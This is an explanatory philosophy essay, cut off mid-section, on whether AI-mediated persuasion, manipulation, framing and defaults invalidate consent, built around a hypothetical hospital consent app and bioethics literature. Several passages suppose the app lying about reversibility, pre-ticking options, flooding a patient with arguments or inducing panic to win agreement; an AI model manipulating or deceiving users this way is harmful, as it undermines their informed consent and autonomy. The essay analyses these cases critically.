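# Whether influence that bypasses deliberation undermines consent to AI-mediated decisions

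## What makes consent valid, and how can an AI system affect it?

Consent is the act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Surgeons need it before they operate, researchers before they enrol a volunteer, and charities before they take a donation. A person may now consent after talking with an AI system that informs, reassures or encourages them, which raises the question of whether that conversation can make their consent invalid.

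Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical case in *Consent-GPT*. Jane, a mother of three, has decided with her doctor to have a tubal ligation, an operation that permanently sterilises her by closing her fallopian tubes. The hospital sends her a link to an app that runs on a large language model (software that generates text in reply to what a user types). The app is designed to be friendly and easy to understand, and Jane can ask it anything for some weeks before the operation. She writes that the procedure sounds invasive and risky, but that she does not want to upset her partner. The reply is that the decision should be primarily about her, that less permanent forms of contraception exist, and that she might talk to her partner, her doctor or a counsellor. Her doctor receives a transcript and, on the day of the operation, briefly goes over the information with her before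 she signs the consent form.

Nothing in this exchange looks sinister. But a system designed differently could have answered the same message by, for instance, warmly assuring Jane that most women are glad afterwards and that her partner will be relieved. Whether her signature would then still permit the surgery depends on what valid consent requires.

### What consent does

Valid consent makes surgery on a competent patient appropriate when it would otherwise be assault. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) attribute this change to the patient's waiving a right, and they add that he is free to waive it foolishly. Someone can validly consent to a lip piercing that she will later regret. If a doctor lies to a patient about what an operation involves, the patient can fail to give valid consent even if the operation would be best for him. A good or bad outcome therefore doesn't prove whether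 consent was valid. An AI system that reliably steered people towards better choices could still leave them without valid consent.

### The five conditions

Bioethicists commonly list five conditions that must all be met for consent to be valid: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and an expression of consent.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to deliberate about the choice at hand, weighing reasons for and against it in light of one's own values. A patient with moderate dementia who cannot recall what her doctor told her thirty seconds ago lacks the capacity to decide about cancer treatment, even if she still recognises her family and has preferences. Capacity varies with the decision, so a person may be able to choose her clothes but not whether to join a clinical trial. DeGrazia and Millum acknowledge that they have no exact threshold for capacity. They give the hard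 case of Alfred, who knows he needs a psychiatric unit's care but walks out because he is addicted to a sedative and hopes to find some outside. Addiction may have left him incapable of staying, or he may simply value relief above treatment, or he may have been able to resist but not tried hard enough.

Whoever asks for consent has a duty to disclose. Suppose Diego has a sore neck and lets a friend twist it, and neither of them knows that the twist goes beyond the safe range. Both are foolish, but Diego's consent is valid. If an osteopath who knows the danger performs the same twist without mentioning it, most people would judge Diego's consent invalid, even though he understands the same amount in both cases. DeGrazia and Millum infer that the disclosure requirement exists to stop one party from controlling another's decision by withholding or falsifying information. The person asking must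 therefore disclose information that she knows, has reason to think is relevant, and thinks the other person would reasonably expect to hear.

This account is harder to apply when software makes the disclosure. Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations, and they also leave things out. In the simulated conversation, Jane complains that the app never told her about the pain. Her case only weakly resembles that of the ignorant friend. The app presumably doesn't intend to control her, and a surgeon who hasn't read the transcript may not know about the omission. But the surgeon knows that the operation hurts, Jane would expect to be told, and the surgeon has a record that would show whether she was.

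Writers disagree about how much a patient must understand to give valid consent. On DeGrazia and Millum's minimal view, she must understand that she is giving consent, how to signal it in that setting, and what it allows the other party to do. On this view, a patient who signs a form thinking it is a petition has not consented, but a volunteer in an early cancer trial who overestimates his chances of benefit has consented if the researchers gave him a fair opportunity to learn the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many writers require more understanding than this, arguing that the purpose of disclosure is comprehension.

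*Empowering Patient Autonomy* suggests that chatbots could help patients give informed consent by adjusting explanations to their questions, offering a choice of languages, and being available at any hour. But patients may click through a chatbot's explanations to reach the signature line, as people do with other digital forms, and Allen and colleagues concede that little is known about this. Consent taken by clinicians can also be poorly informed. In one study they cite, nearly 90% of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks.

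Consent is voluntary only if no one else illegitimately controls the decision. A woman who agrees to a procedure because she fears what her husband will do if she refuses has not consented voluntarily. Jane's reluctance to upset her partner is different, judging by what she has written, because she mentions no threat and people may reasonably count a partner's feelings among their reasons. Since control comes in degrees and consent is either valid or not, there must be some level of control at which consent becomes invalid. DeGrazia and Millum leave the exact level to judgement.

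The person must also express consent through a sign that both sides recognise, such as a signature or a nod. Silence counts as consent when the chair of a meeting asks for objections, but not where no such convention exists. For example, a patient who doesn't carry a card refusing organ donation has not thereby agreed to donate. An app that treated the end of a chat as agreement would have the same problem.

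An AI system can affect all five conditions but cannot certify that they are met. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) conclude that such systems may help explain an operation but cannot establish capacity, voluntariness or final authorisation.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A persuasive chatbot raises the question of whether a patient's consent is voluntary, even when everything it tells the patient is true. Bioethicists approach this question from a classification of influence that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King set out in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) summarises its three categories. Rational persuasion is influence by reason and argument, coercion is influence by irresistible threats of harm, and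 manipulation is non-rational, non-coercive influence that alters either a person's options or their perception of those options.

DeGrazia and Millum give medical examples of persuasion, coercion and manipulation, though their definitions differ slightly from the 1986 ones. A doctor persuades a patient when she lays out the evidence for back surgery and for physiotherapy, and reminds him that his pain tends to come and go. A public pharmacist coerces a patient by refusing to hand over needed medicine without a bribe. In the third example, a patient asks his doctor to transfer his records to another practice, and she sighs, looks him in the eye and tells him how bad she feels about it. If guilt makes him back down, she has manipulated him without lying to him or threatening him.

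The middle category, manipulation, is very broad. Under the 1986 definition, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture manipulates her students, but Blumenthal-Barby objects that few people would call this manipulation. Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. It is especially hard to identify in conversational AI because a single reply can present sound reasons in a manipulative way. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems with humanlike manners, describes how a system can influence users without saying anything false, by using a warm tone, ordering the options to favour one of them, and gently repeating a suggestion until it feels like the user's own idea.

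### Wrongful influence and invalid consent

The fact that someone manipulated Jane into consenting to surgery does not by itself establish that her consent is invalid. Manipulation concerns how someone treated her, while the validity of her consent determines whether the surgeon has permission to operate. If her consent is valid despite the manipulation, she has a grievance against the manipulator, but the operation did not violate the right she waived.

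Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, give an example in which the influence is wrongful but the consent is valid. A member of the Hare Krishna religious movement hands a passer-by a flower, tells her it is a gift, and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the movement, but she feels bad about walking on after taking the flower, so she gives him some cash. Mandava and Millum hold that he wronged her because he exploited her readiness to return a favour, leading her to act on an impulse she would reject on reflection. They class this as a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but other considerations may outweigh it. Her consent is still valid because she knew what she was giving and to whom, and she could have walked away. She therefore cannot reclaim the money if she later changes her mind. By contrast,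 if Bill sells Anne a bicycle by lying to her that it is in perfect shape, her consent to the sale is invalid because he deceived her about what she was agreeing to.

DeGrazia and Millum give a medical version of the flower case. A man with treatable cancer refuses chemotherapy because of the nausea and hair loss, though his doctors have given him all the information and recommended the treatment. The doctors learn from his family that he has a soft spot for a younger doctor, who reminds him of the daughter he never had, and they send her in. She listens to his stories, laughs at his jokes, scolds him a little and asks why he is delaying. He agrees because he wants to please her. DeGrazia and Millum judge that she manipulated him but that his consent is still valid. They think the manipulation may have been justified if the expected benefit was large enough and the team lacked a less objectionable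 way to win his agreement.

These verdicts need some caution because Joseph Millum co-wrote both works, so they represent one position rather than two independent ones. The position is also contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that many medical ethicists think manipulation does undermine the validity of consent. The examples also favor the conclusion, since one involves only a little cash and the other a treatment that is very much in the patient's interest. If the chemotherapy were instead an experimental drug of doubtful benefit, with the same full disclosure and charming doctor, some readers would be less sure that the patient's consent was valid. DeGrazia and Millum would apparently have to reply that it was, and that the change removes only the justification for the manipulation.

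Even if one rejects their view of manipulation, whether an influence wrongs someone is a separate question from whether it invalidates her consent. Suppose a doctor threatens to reveal a trivial medical detail to a patient's child unless the patient agrees to a procedure. The threat is wrong, but it may be too weak to control her decision, in which case her consent is still valid. (Medical practice tends to be stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat of even slight pain would ordinarily invalidate consent.) Conversely, the patient who mistook the consent form for a petition has not consented, though perhaps nobody has wronged her.

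### Where the AI system stands in the transaction

An AI-mediated decision can take three forms, and they differ in who is responsible for the influence.

In the first, the system advises someone who then consents to another party. Imagine that Jane took her doubts to a general-purpose chatbot at home and never mentioned it. The surgeon has disclosed everything and put no pressure on her, so any improper influence came from outside. Philosophers have not settled what outside influence does to consent even where it takes the crude form of a threat. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, report general agreement that consent is invalid when the person who receives it is also the one who made the threat. Third-party threats divide opinion:

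- On the view defended in *Consent Under Pressure* (2014), they invalidate consent in just the same way, so long as they are illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision.
- Kiener (2021) makes validity depend on the behaviour of the person who receives the consent. Coercion defeats consent "obtained by" it, but not consent "merely motivated by" it.
- Bajaj and Tomlin themselves argue for partial validity.

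The surgeon's knowledge seems to matter too. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives an example in which a surgeon does wrong to operate if she knows that the patient's family threatened to cut him off unless he signed. A chatbot's encouragement is much weaker pressure, and a surgeon would seldom know about it. Anyone who thinks consent can be valid despite a third party's threats has even more reason to think it can be valid despite a chatbot's encouragement.

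In the second form, the system obtains the consent itself or handles most of the process, as Jane's app does. There is then no outsider to blame, because the hospital chose the app, and the app's replies replace what a junior doctor would otherwise have told her. Allen and colleagues keep the final responsibility with the treating doctor, in line with British professional guidance on delegating consent to colleagues. A shop's AI sales assistant or a charity's fundraising bot would be in the same position as Jane's app, acting for an organisation that wants the person to agree.

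The third form is delegation. A person authorises an AI system to buy, book or invest for them, or to choose among treatments, and consents once to the delegation rather than to each decision that follows. Some patients have long preferred to let their doctor decide. Bioethicists usually disapprove of such "carte blanche" consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a waiver that the patient can withdraw at any time is easier to accept. By the same reasoning, the validity of delegating to an AI system should depend partly on whether the person knew the range of what they were authorising and could stop it.

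Influence can also lead a user to delegate her decisions in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the influencer's advice. A user who delegates for that reason has still apparently agreed, but *Situating Vulnerability* warns against treating surface agreement as evidence that the decision is her own. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) extends the worry to guidance that stops short of delegation, because a path can feel chosen even when the user had little chance to form, test or revise the choice. A user without much support may have no advice from family or professionals to compare with the system's suggestion.

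## How does bypassing deliberation differ from undermining the capacity for it?

A chatbot bypasses someone's deliberation when it changes her decision in a way that does not depend on her weighing of reasons, and it undermines her capacity to deliberate when it leaves her less able to weigh reasons. Philosophers often group the two together. According to Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the dominant view of manipulation is that a manipulator must either bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. Gorin thinks this view is false, and his objections help to distinguish bypassing from subverting. But writers use "bypassing" in at least three ways, so the term needs clarifying first.

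### What counts as bypassing

Taken literally, bypassing means that the person's reasoning plays no part. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a Coke though they never notice the message, and hypnosis is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well such techniques work, so these cases are largely imagined. Gorin also borrows some from science fiction-style thought experiments. In one, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man named Black can control Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses. In another, by Alfred Mele, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic called Beth into working harder.

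This meaning is clear, but it covers almost nothing that people ordinarily do to each other. The encyclopedia's entry opens with ten everyday tactics, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and playing on someone's fears, and none of them cuts out the other person's reasoning completely. A chatbot that persuades in words doesn't cut it out completely either, since the user has to read and understand its replies.

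A looser meaning requires only that the person not consciously notice the influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) similarly defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This fits framing effects, in which describing the same facts in different words changes a choice. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and they may not notice that the wording affected their choice.

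Manipulation can be obvious to the person being manipulated. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing, and most people can tell when they are being guilt-tripped. Some defenders of the view that manipulation is always covert reply that the manipulator's real intention stays hidden, but the teenager's intention is as obvious as the nagging. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the commercial example of a "roach motel", a service so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they can see what the company is doing to them. Klenk also points out that many hidden influences are innocent, because much ordinary thinking relies on mental shortcuts that people don't notice themselves using. His moral worry is that if manipulation is hidden by definition, the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, when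 regulators should be dealing with the manipulators.

Covertness is also a poor guide to whether an influence engaged someone's reasoning. A patient who knows about framing effects can still find 90% survival more comforting than 10% mortality. Someone who believes a lie doesn't know she is being deceived, but the lie usually works because she reasons from it.

In the broadest sense, an influence bypasses deliberation if it introduces anything non-rational into the process. The encyclopedia cites Joseph Raz in support of this reading. He wrote that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The person may still deliberate at length, so the manipulator bypasses rational deliberation in particular.

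This broad meaning condemns many harmless things. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new and still be a fair warning. Someone who asks a bully to imagine being on the receiving end is appealing to feeling more than to fact, and an applicant who dresses up for an interview gives the employer very little evidence of what he is usually like. Klenk adds the example of testimony, since people accept most of what a credible source tells them without working through it. Counting appropriate emotional appeals as rational might rescue the broad meaning, but it requires knowing which appeals are appropriate, which is more or less what the idea of bypassing was supposed to explain. Dowding and Oprea (2024) similarly argue in *Manipulation in politics and public policy* that many philosophical accounts of manipulation overlook how far actual people fall short of the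 rational ideal. If nobody's deliberation is free of non-rational influences, then we learn little about a patient's consent by finding one in her decision.

Defining bypassing by how the influence works avoids the worst of these problems. An influence bypasses a person's deliberation if it changes her decision other than through her weighing of reasons, even if she is deliberating at the time and is aware of the influence. Feelings can be part of that weighing. For example, Jane may learn something from her dread of another pregnancy about how much she would mind one. A rough test is whether the influence would have worked regardless of what she cared about. The definition does not depend on the influencer's intentions, so it can apply to an AI system whether or not the system has any.

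### Manipulation that works through reason

Manipulation does not require bypassing in this sense. Gorin imagines Jones, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God and Scripture but quotes the Bible at public appearances to win over religious conservatives. If they vote for him because of this, he has plausibly manipulated them. But Jones is relying on their ability to reason, since they have to infer from the quotations that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

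Jones did not bypass the voters' reasoning, but he may still have subverted it. Gorin considers several things that "subverting" could mean. One is producing a state of mind that stops people from reasoning properly, as when officials frighten the public before pushing through a security bill, so that anxious citizens give too much weight to safety. But a manipulator can also exploit a weakness that was already there. In another of Gorin's examples, Ms Jackson is 90, has at most six months to live, and wants every treatment that might help her. Dr Rasmussin thinks that one expensive treatment would be wasted on her. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% do not, and she turns it down. On Gorin's reading, the doctor has used a known bias to get a decision that goes against her values, without putting her in a state that prevents her from deliberating.

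"Subverting" could therefore mean anything that keeps a person from reasoning well, whether the manipulator caused the fault or only exploited it. Gorin's counterexample is a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie. He first spends two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her throughout, although all his arguments were good and she was reasonable to trust him.

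Many readers would naturally find no fault in the friend's reasoning, which limits what the example can prove about consent. Some might say that the schemer was only preparing to manipulate her. Even if Gorin is right to call it manipulation, she decided well and for good reasons, so calling it manipulation doesn't by itself show that her deliberation was defective. The election example is more troubling because the voters reasoned from a false impression of Jones.

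A manipulator can also exploit feelings that are working as they should. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents because he expects their complaints to put off undecided voters and so help his campaign. The opponents' anger is a reasonable response to what he said. Klenk calls this "hijacking", and it is another reason not to treat every emotional influence as a failure of reason.

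Several philosophers now hold that manipulation harms a person's reasoning without bypassing it. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, uses non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo, in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), argues that a manipulator exploits someone's ability to act for reasons in order to undermine her efforts to respond to them well. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, her capacity "is not extinguished, but exploited". Jones's voters illustrate this distinction between efforts and capacity. They tried to choose a candidate who shared their beliefs and failed, but they were no worse at choosing candidates than before.

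Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposed in a 2025 book that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. With trickery, the mistake is a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. With pressure, it is akrasia, or choosing against one's own better judgement. The nagged parent, for instance, thinks the phone is a waste of money but buys it anyway. Noggle's theory therefore accounts for nagging and guilt trips, which the covert view does not cover.

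Both proposals have gaps. "Responding to reasons" could refer to the reasons a person believes she has or to the reasons she actually has, and according to the entry, accounts like Renzo's are hard to evaluate until someone settles which is meant. The entry also leaves open whether pressure works through akrasia. The parent might calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, in which case buying it would not be a mistake in his own judgment.

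### Influence that counters reason

Blumenthal-Barby's division of the influences that lie between argument and force looks closer to the difference between bypassing and undermining. She says that framing, setting defaults, arranging someone's surroundings, and priming them with cues they don't consciously notice all bypass reason. Other influences counter it, such as social pressure, inducing a feeling, or playing on a desire. People are often quite aware of influences that counter their reason, but they often don't notice those that bypass it.

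Blumenthal-Barby accepts that her categories overlap and depend on context. A social norm bypasses a woman's reason if she hears that 86% of the population wears seat belts and then buckles up without thinking about it. If her boss holds a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers and she feels pressured to get the shot, a social norm has countered her reason. An offer of money to join a weight-loss programme can be both a reason to consider and a temptation. Blumenthal-Barby also thinks that none of these categories settles whether an influence is permissible.

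An influence can counter someone's reason without weakening her capacity to use it. A cash offer may tempt a person against her better judgement and still leave her fully able to think it over. Tiredness gives her no motive for choosing one option over another, but it makes comparing them harder. Blumenthal-Barby classifies influences partly by whether people notice them and partly by whether they oppose a person's judgement. But to find out whether an influence has damaged someone's ability to deliberate, one has to look at what she can still do afterwards.

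### One operation, four influences

An influence can therefore bypass deliberation without undermining the capacity for it, and vice versa. Suppose Jane is undecided between the operation and a contraceptive implant, and whoever designed the hospital's app wants her to choose the operation. The table gives four ways the app might get her agreement.

| | Jane can weigh reasons as well as before | Jane is less able to weigh reasons |
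|---|---|---|
| Her weighing of reasons changes the decision | A lie about whether the operation is reversible | An exhausting flood of true arguments |
| Something else changes the decision | A form with the operation already selected | Panic that makes her accept at once |

The form lists both options, with the operation already ticked. Jane opens it while making dinner and presses "confirm". She would have confirmed the implant if that had been ticked instead. The default bypassed her deliberation but didn't affect her ability to deliberate. If her sister rang a minute later and asked why she had chosen the operation, Jane could go through the advantages and disadvantages as well as ever, and she might change her mind.

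This verdict depends on how Jane understood the tick. If she assumed that the hospital selects whatever its doctors recommend, she treated the default as advice, and it influenced her through her reasoning. The same form might therefore bypass deliberation in some patients but not in others. If the hospital actually selects whichever option earns it more money, a patient who took the default as advice has reasoned from a false assumption, which is a different problem from having her deliberation bypassed.

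Now suppose the app sends Jane forty arguments for the operation over one evening. Every argument is true and relevant, and she could answer any one of them when rested. By midnight she can't remember what she thought of the first ten, and she agrees because the ones she remembers favour the operation. She decides by weighing reasons, so the app has not bypassed her deliberation, but the messages have worn her out and she weighs the reasons badly.

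The encyclopedia reports a related suggestion by Michael Cholbi, who draws on ego depletion, the theory that resisting temptation uses up self-control. He thinks that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Jane's case doesn't need that theory, because it requires only that tired people lose track of things. The flood may not be manipulation. The encyclopedia says that continuing to offer rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that she doesn't want them seems excessive but not manipulative. If so, an influence that many definitions of manipulation would miss can still weaken a person's capacity to deliberate.

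Small changes to the story would move it elsewhere in the table. Jane might agree just to stop the messages, like a customer who gives up trying to cancel a subscription. She might then be thinking clearly and responding to a real nuisance, though one the app had created. Or she might be so tired that she pressed "yes" without considering anything. The app would then have bypassed her deliberation as well as weakened her capacity for it.

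Fear is the most variable of the four. Suppose the app gives Jane an accurate but horribly detailed account of how women have died in childbirth, and adds that the last surgical slot this month is about to be taken. She panics and accepts within seconds, because accepting makes the fear stop. She did not decide by weighing reasons, and while she was panicking she could hardly have weighed them if she had tried.

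A slightly calmer Jane might be more like the citizens in Gorin's security example. She would compare the operation with the implant, but fear would make every danger of pregnancy seem larger than it is. Her deliberation would then be worse even though the app had not bypassed it. Panic can also keep someone from acting on her judgment. Gorin describes someone who has decided to go to the theatre but turns back on the way because her companion deliberately triggers her compulsion to check the stove. Jane could similarly judge that she ought to sleep on the decision and still press "accept".

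Some appeals to fear neither bypass deliberation nor undermine the capacity for it. In one of Blumenthal-Barby's examples, a doctor shows a patient a vivid video of what might happen without surgery because he believes that talking it through would not help the patient appreciate the consequences. If he is right, the video may leave the patient better able to weigh the danger.

Some effects on capacity also last longer than others. Jane's panic may be over by morning, and she may recover from the flood of arguments after a night's sleep. But a system that gradually convinced her she was bad at making medical decisions could leave her less able to make them for years, even if it never frightened or tired her.

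For the lie, suppose that Jane is calm and well rested. She has been leaning towards the implant because she might want another child, and she asks whether the operation can be undone. The app falsely replies that reversal is quick and nearly always works, so she chooses the operation. Here her weighing of reasons did change the decision, and the lie would have made no difference if she had been certain that she wanted no more children. She also keeps her ability to deliberate. If someone told her the truth, she would see at once that she had lost her main reason for choosing the operation.

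### Why deception needs its own name

A lie of this kind misdirects Jane's deliberation by giving her false or skewed material to reason with. It neither bypasses her deliberation nor undermines her capacity for it, so a hospital that checked its app only for those two problems would miss it. Yet of the four, it is the clearest threat to her consent, for the same reason that Bill's lie about the bicycle invalidated Anne's agreement to buy it.

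A false belief does not seem enough to reduce someone's capacity, because a patient whose doctor had made an honest mistake would then have reduced capacity too. This is a problem for classifying the lie as undermining on the grounds that Jane can no longer respond to the reasons she really has. Renzo's account gives that classification some support, since a deceived person's efforts to respond to her reasons do fail. But bioethicists have good practical grounds for treating capacity and disclosure as separate conditions of consent. Telling a patient the truth is the remedy for a lie, but a patient who lacks capacity needs time to recover it or someone to decide for her.

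Definitions of manipulation differ over whether it includes lying. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes manipulation from deception by describing it as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) also lists lies as a separate wrong. Those who define manipulation as trickery treat deception as one form of it. Whichever definition is right, failing to respect a capacity is different from reducing it. Someone who designs an app to lie about reversal disrespects Jane's ability to choose without reducing it.

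The app could misdirect deliberation without saying anything false, by listing six benefits of the operation and leaving out the pain. The osteopath also misdirected Diego's deliberation by keeping quiet about the danger of twisting his neck, but the friend who didn't know about the danger did not.

Framing effects are harder to classify. Blumenthal-Barby classes them as bypassing reason, and Ms Jackson's decision does seem to have depended on the wording rather than on anything she learned about the treatment. But a 10% death rate is a relevant fact, and she presumably weighed it. One way to decide is to imagine that Dr Rasmussin had given her both figures. If she would then have asked for the treatment, the one-sided figure seems to have misdirected her. If she would have understood that the two figures meant the same thing but still recoiled from the treatment whenever he mentioned deaths,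 then the wording affected her independently of her weighing of reasons.

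## Does bypassing deliberation make consent invalid?

The basic argument that bypassing deliberation makes consent invalid is that consent should express a person's own judgement, and a decision reached without deliberation does not. For example, a surgeon is permitted to operate on Jane because she has decided to have the operation, and he takes her signature as evidence of that decision. If a pre-ticked box or a well-chosen phrase led her to sign without deliberating, her signature would be better evidence of what the form's designer wanted than of what she wanted.

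A lack of deliberation does not by itself make consent invalid, because people often give valid consent without deliberating. When someone buys an ice cream on a whim, the seller may still keep the money. The argument that bypassing deliberation invalidates consent also needs the claim that someone else controlled the decision.

### When influence becomes control

Faden and Beauchamp made control central to their 1986 account of informed consent. As Mandava and Millum describe it, influences lie on a spectrum of control, with persuasion at one end and coercion at the other. A decision is autonomous only if it is "substantially non-controlled" by anyone except the person making it. Manipulation can fall anywhere on the spectrum, so only some manipulation invalidates consent.

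The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from their book. A doctor makes clear she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced he should take it, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. He finds it awkward and difficult to resist her, though not overwhelmingly so. This puts him somewhere in the middle of the spectrum, but it doesn't settle whether his consent is valid.

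Mandava and Millum complain that Faden and Beauchamp give no criterion for deciding which manipulation is substantially controlling. Two people could accept the whole account and still disagree about the intimidated patient. A usable criterion would have to concern how the influence works, or what it leaves the person able to do, rather than how reliably it changes decisions. A sound argument for surgery may convince almost everyone who hears it, and nobody thinks this invalidates their consent. A default may sway only a few people, yet those few did not decide by weighing reasons.

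### A test borrowed from duress

Mandava and Millum try to supply the missing criterion. They first divide manipulation into three kinds. Deceptive manipulation gives someone false beliefs about her choice, as Bill did when he lied to Anne about the bicycle. Motivational manipulation makes someone act on a desire she would reject on reflection, as the passer-by did when she gave money because she had accepted a flower. Mandava and Millum also put Australia's drab olive cigarette packets in this category. The government chose the colour because young people dislike it, but a packet's colour is no reason to smoke or not.

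Circumstantial manipulation uses wrongful means to change the options themselves. Suppose Peter invites his friend John to an expensive restaurant, planning to leave his wallet at home. When the bill comes, Peter says that he forgot his wallet and lives too far away to fetch it. John believes in standing by his friends and would never leave a bill unpaid, so he pays for both of them. Peter's deceit led John into this situation, but John understands the choice he now faces perfectly well, and paying may be the most reasonable thing to do.

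To find out which of these invalidates consent, Mandava and Millum ask why coercion does, since coercion is the clearest case. Not every threat is strong enough to invalidate consent; someone threatened with a splash of water on her shoes would probably laugh it off. Mandava and Millum suggest that a threat becomes controlling when we would no longer hold the threatened person morally responsible for what she does. For example, a cashier who empties the till for an armed robber has done nothing wrong. In such cases of duress, people stop being responsible roughly when they have no reasonable alternative to complying, and they apply the same standard to consent.

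Motivational manipulation passes this test because the passer-by had the same alternatives after taking the flower as before, including walking away. Circumstantial manipulation passes too, at least in the restaurant, because John could have paid his half and left. He has a complaint against Peter, but Peter has not robbed him. Bill deceived Anne, so her consent fails the conditions of disclosure and understanding whether or not she had alternatives. Mandava and Millum conclude that only deceptive manipulation invalidates consent.

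In a trial of an influenza vaccine in the Gambia, some mothers told interviewers that they had enrolled their children partly because they saw other mothers joining. Mandava and Millum imagine researchers who exploit this by asking the keenest mothers to speak first at information sessions. They think the researchers would wrong the mothers who then enrolled their children. But those mothers would know what the trial involved and could refuse to take part, so their consent could still be valid.

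On this view, an influence that only changes what someone feels like doing may wrong her, but it leaves her consent valid. The problem is that this answer follows automatically from the test used. Motivational manipulation by definition leaves a person's outward options unchanged, so a test based only on those options could never count it as invalidating consent, however powerful it was.

### Perfect hypnosis

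Hypnosis that worked as well as it does in films would be a hard case for this test. Suppose a clinic hypnotises Jane during what she thinks is a relaxation session. The next day she reads an accurate consent form and understands all of it. Nobody threatens her, and a nurse would book her in for the implant instead if she asked. Then the surgeon says a trigger word, and she signs for the operation. She would have signed even if she had been certain she wanted another child.

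The clinic has disclosed the facts about the operation, Jane understands them, and she still has a reasonable alternative. Yet it is hard to believe that the surgeon has her permission. Her consent would look no better if the surgeon told her about the hypnosis just before he said the word and knowing did not help her resist, so the problem does not seem to be that the clinic deceived her by keeping quiet about it.

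Mandava and Millum can explain this case if they rely on responsibility and drop the question about alternatives. If the hypnotist had made Jane empty a till, few people would blame her, although she had the reasonable alternative of leaving it shut. The two questions have the same answer in a robbery because the robber changes the cashier's options, but the answers can differ when someone influences the person directly. Mandava and Millum could instead count an alternative only if the person is able to take it. They mention in a note that Harry Frankfurt describes coercion in roughly this way, by its psychological effect, so that a person is coerced if they cannot resist the threat.

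Under either repair, the test depends on what a person was able to do, so motivational manipulation no longer passes automatically and each case must be examined separately. The passer-by still passes, because she would presumably have said no if the man with the flower had asked for a month's wages, or if she had needed her last coins for the bus. Her own reasons still limited what he could get from her, whereas nothing Jane cared about could have kept her from signing. Many cases lie between these two, and neither repair determines how much of a person's ability to refuse must remain. This brings back some of the vagueness that Mandava and Millum found in Faden and Beauchamp.

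The hypnotised Jane lacks decision-making capacity only if capacity includes being able to act on one's conclusions. She can weigh the operation against the implant as well as anyone, but her weighing has no effect on what she signs. If she does lack capacity, Mandava and Millum's theory doesn't apply to her, because it covers only people who are able to consent.

The form with the operation already ticked is much closer to the flower case than to the hypnosis case. Jane could have changed the selection with one press, and she surely would have if the ticked option had been something she dreaded. If she noticed which option she was confirming, the default alone does not seem to invalidate her consent. If she was too busy with dinner to notice, she may not have understood that she was agreeing to an operation, which could make her consent invalid.

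### Survival rates and death rates

Framing effects are a better test than hypnosis because they are real and measurable. In the best-known medical experiment, McNeil and colleagues (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many people would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die.

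*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reproduces the wording. In the survival version, 90 of every 100 surgery patients live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Surgery is therefore riskier at first but better in the long run. The mortality version gives the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. Of the people who read the survival version, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read the mortality version. The wording influenced the physicians as well as the other participants.

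The gap between the two rates gives the smallest possible share of people whose choice turned on the wording. Take 100 people like those in the experiment. After reading the survival figures, 75 of them would choose surgery, and after reading the death figures, 58 would. Even if all 58 are among the 75, that leaves 17 who would choose surgery only after reading about survival. The true number could be higher, because some people might react the opposite way and choose surgery only after reading about deaths. Every person who does so has to be offset by one more who switches in the usual direction, or the gap would shrink. At the extreme, 42 people could switch one way and 25 the other, so the wording decides the choice of at least 17 people in 100 and at most 67. (This assumes that the two groups were alike and ignores chance variation.)

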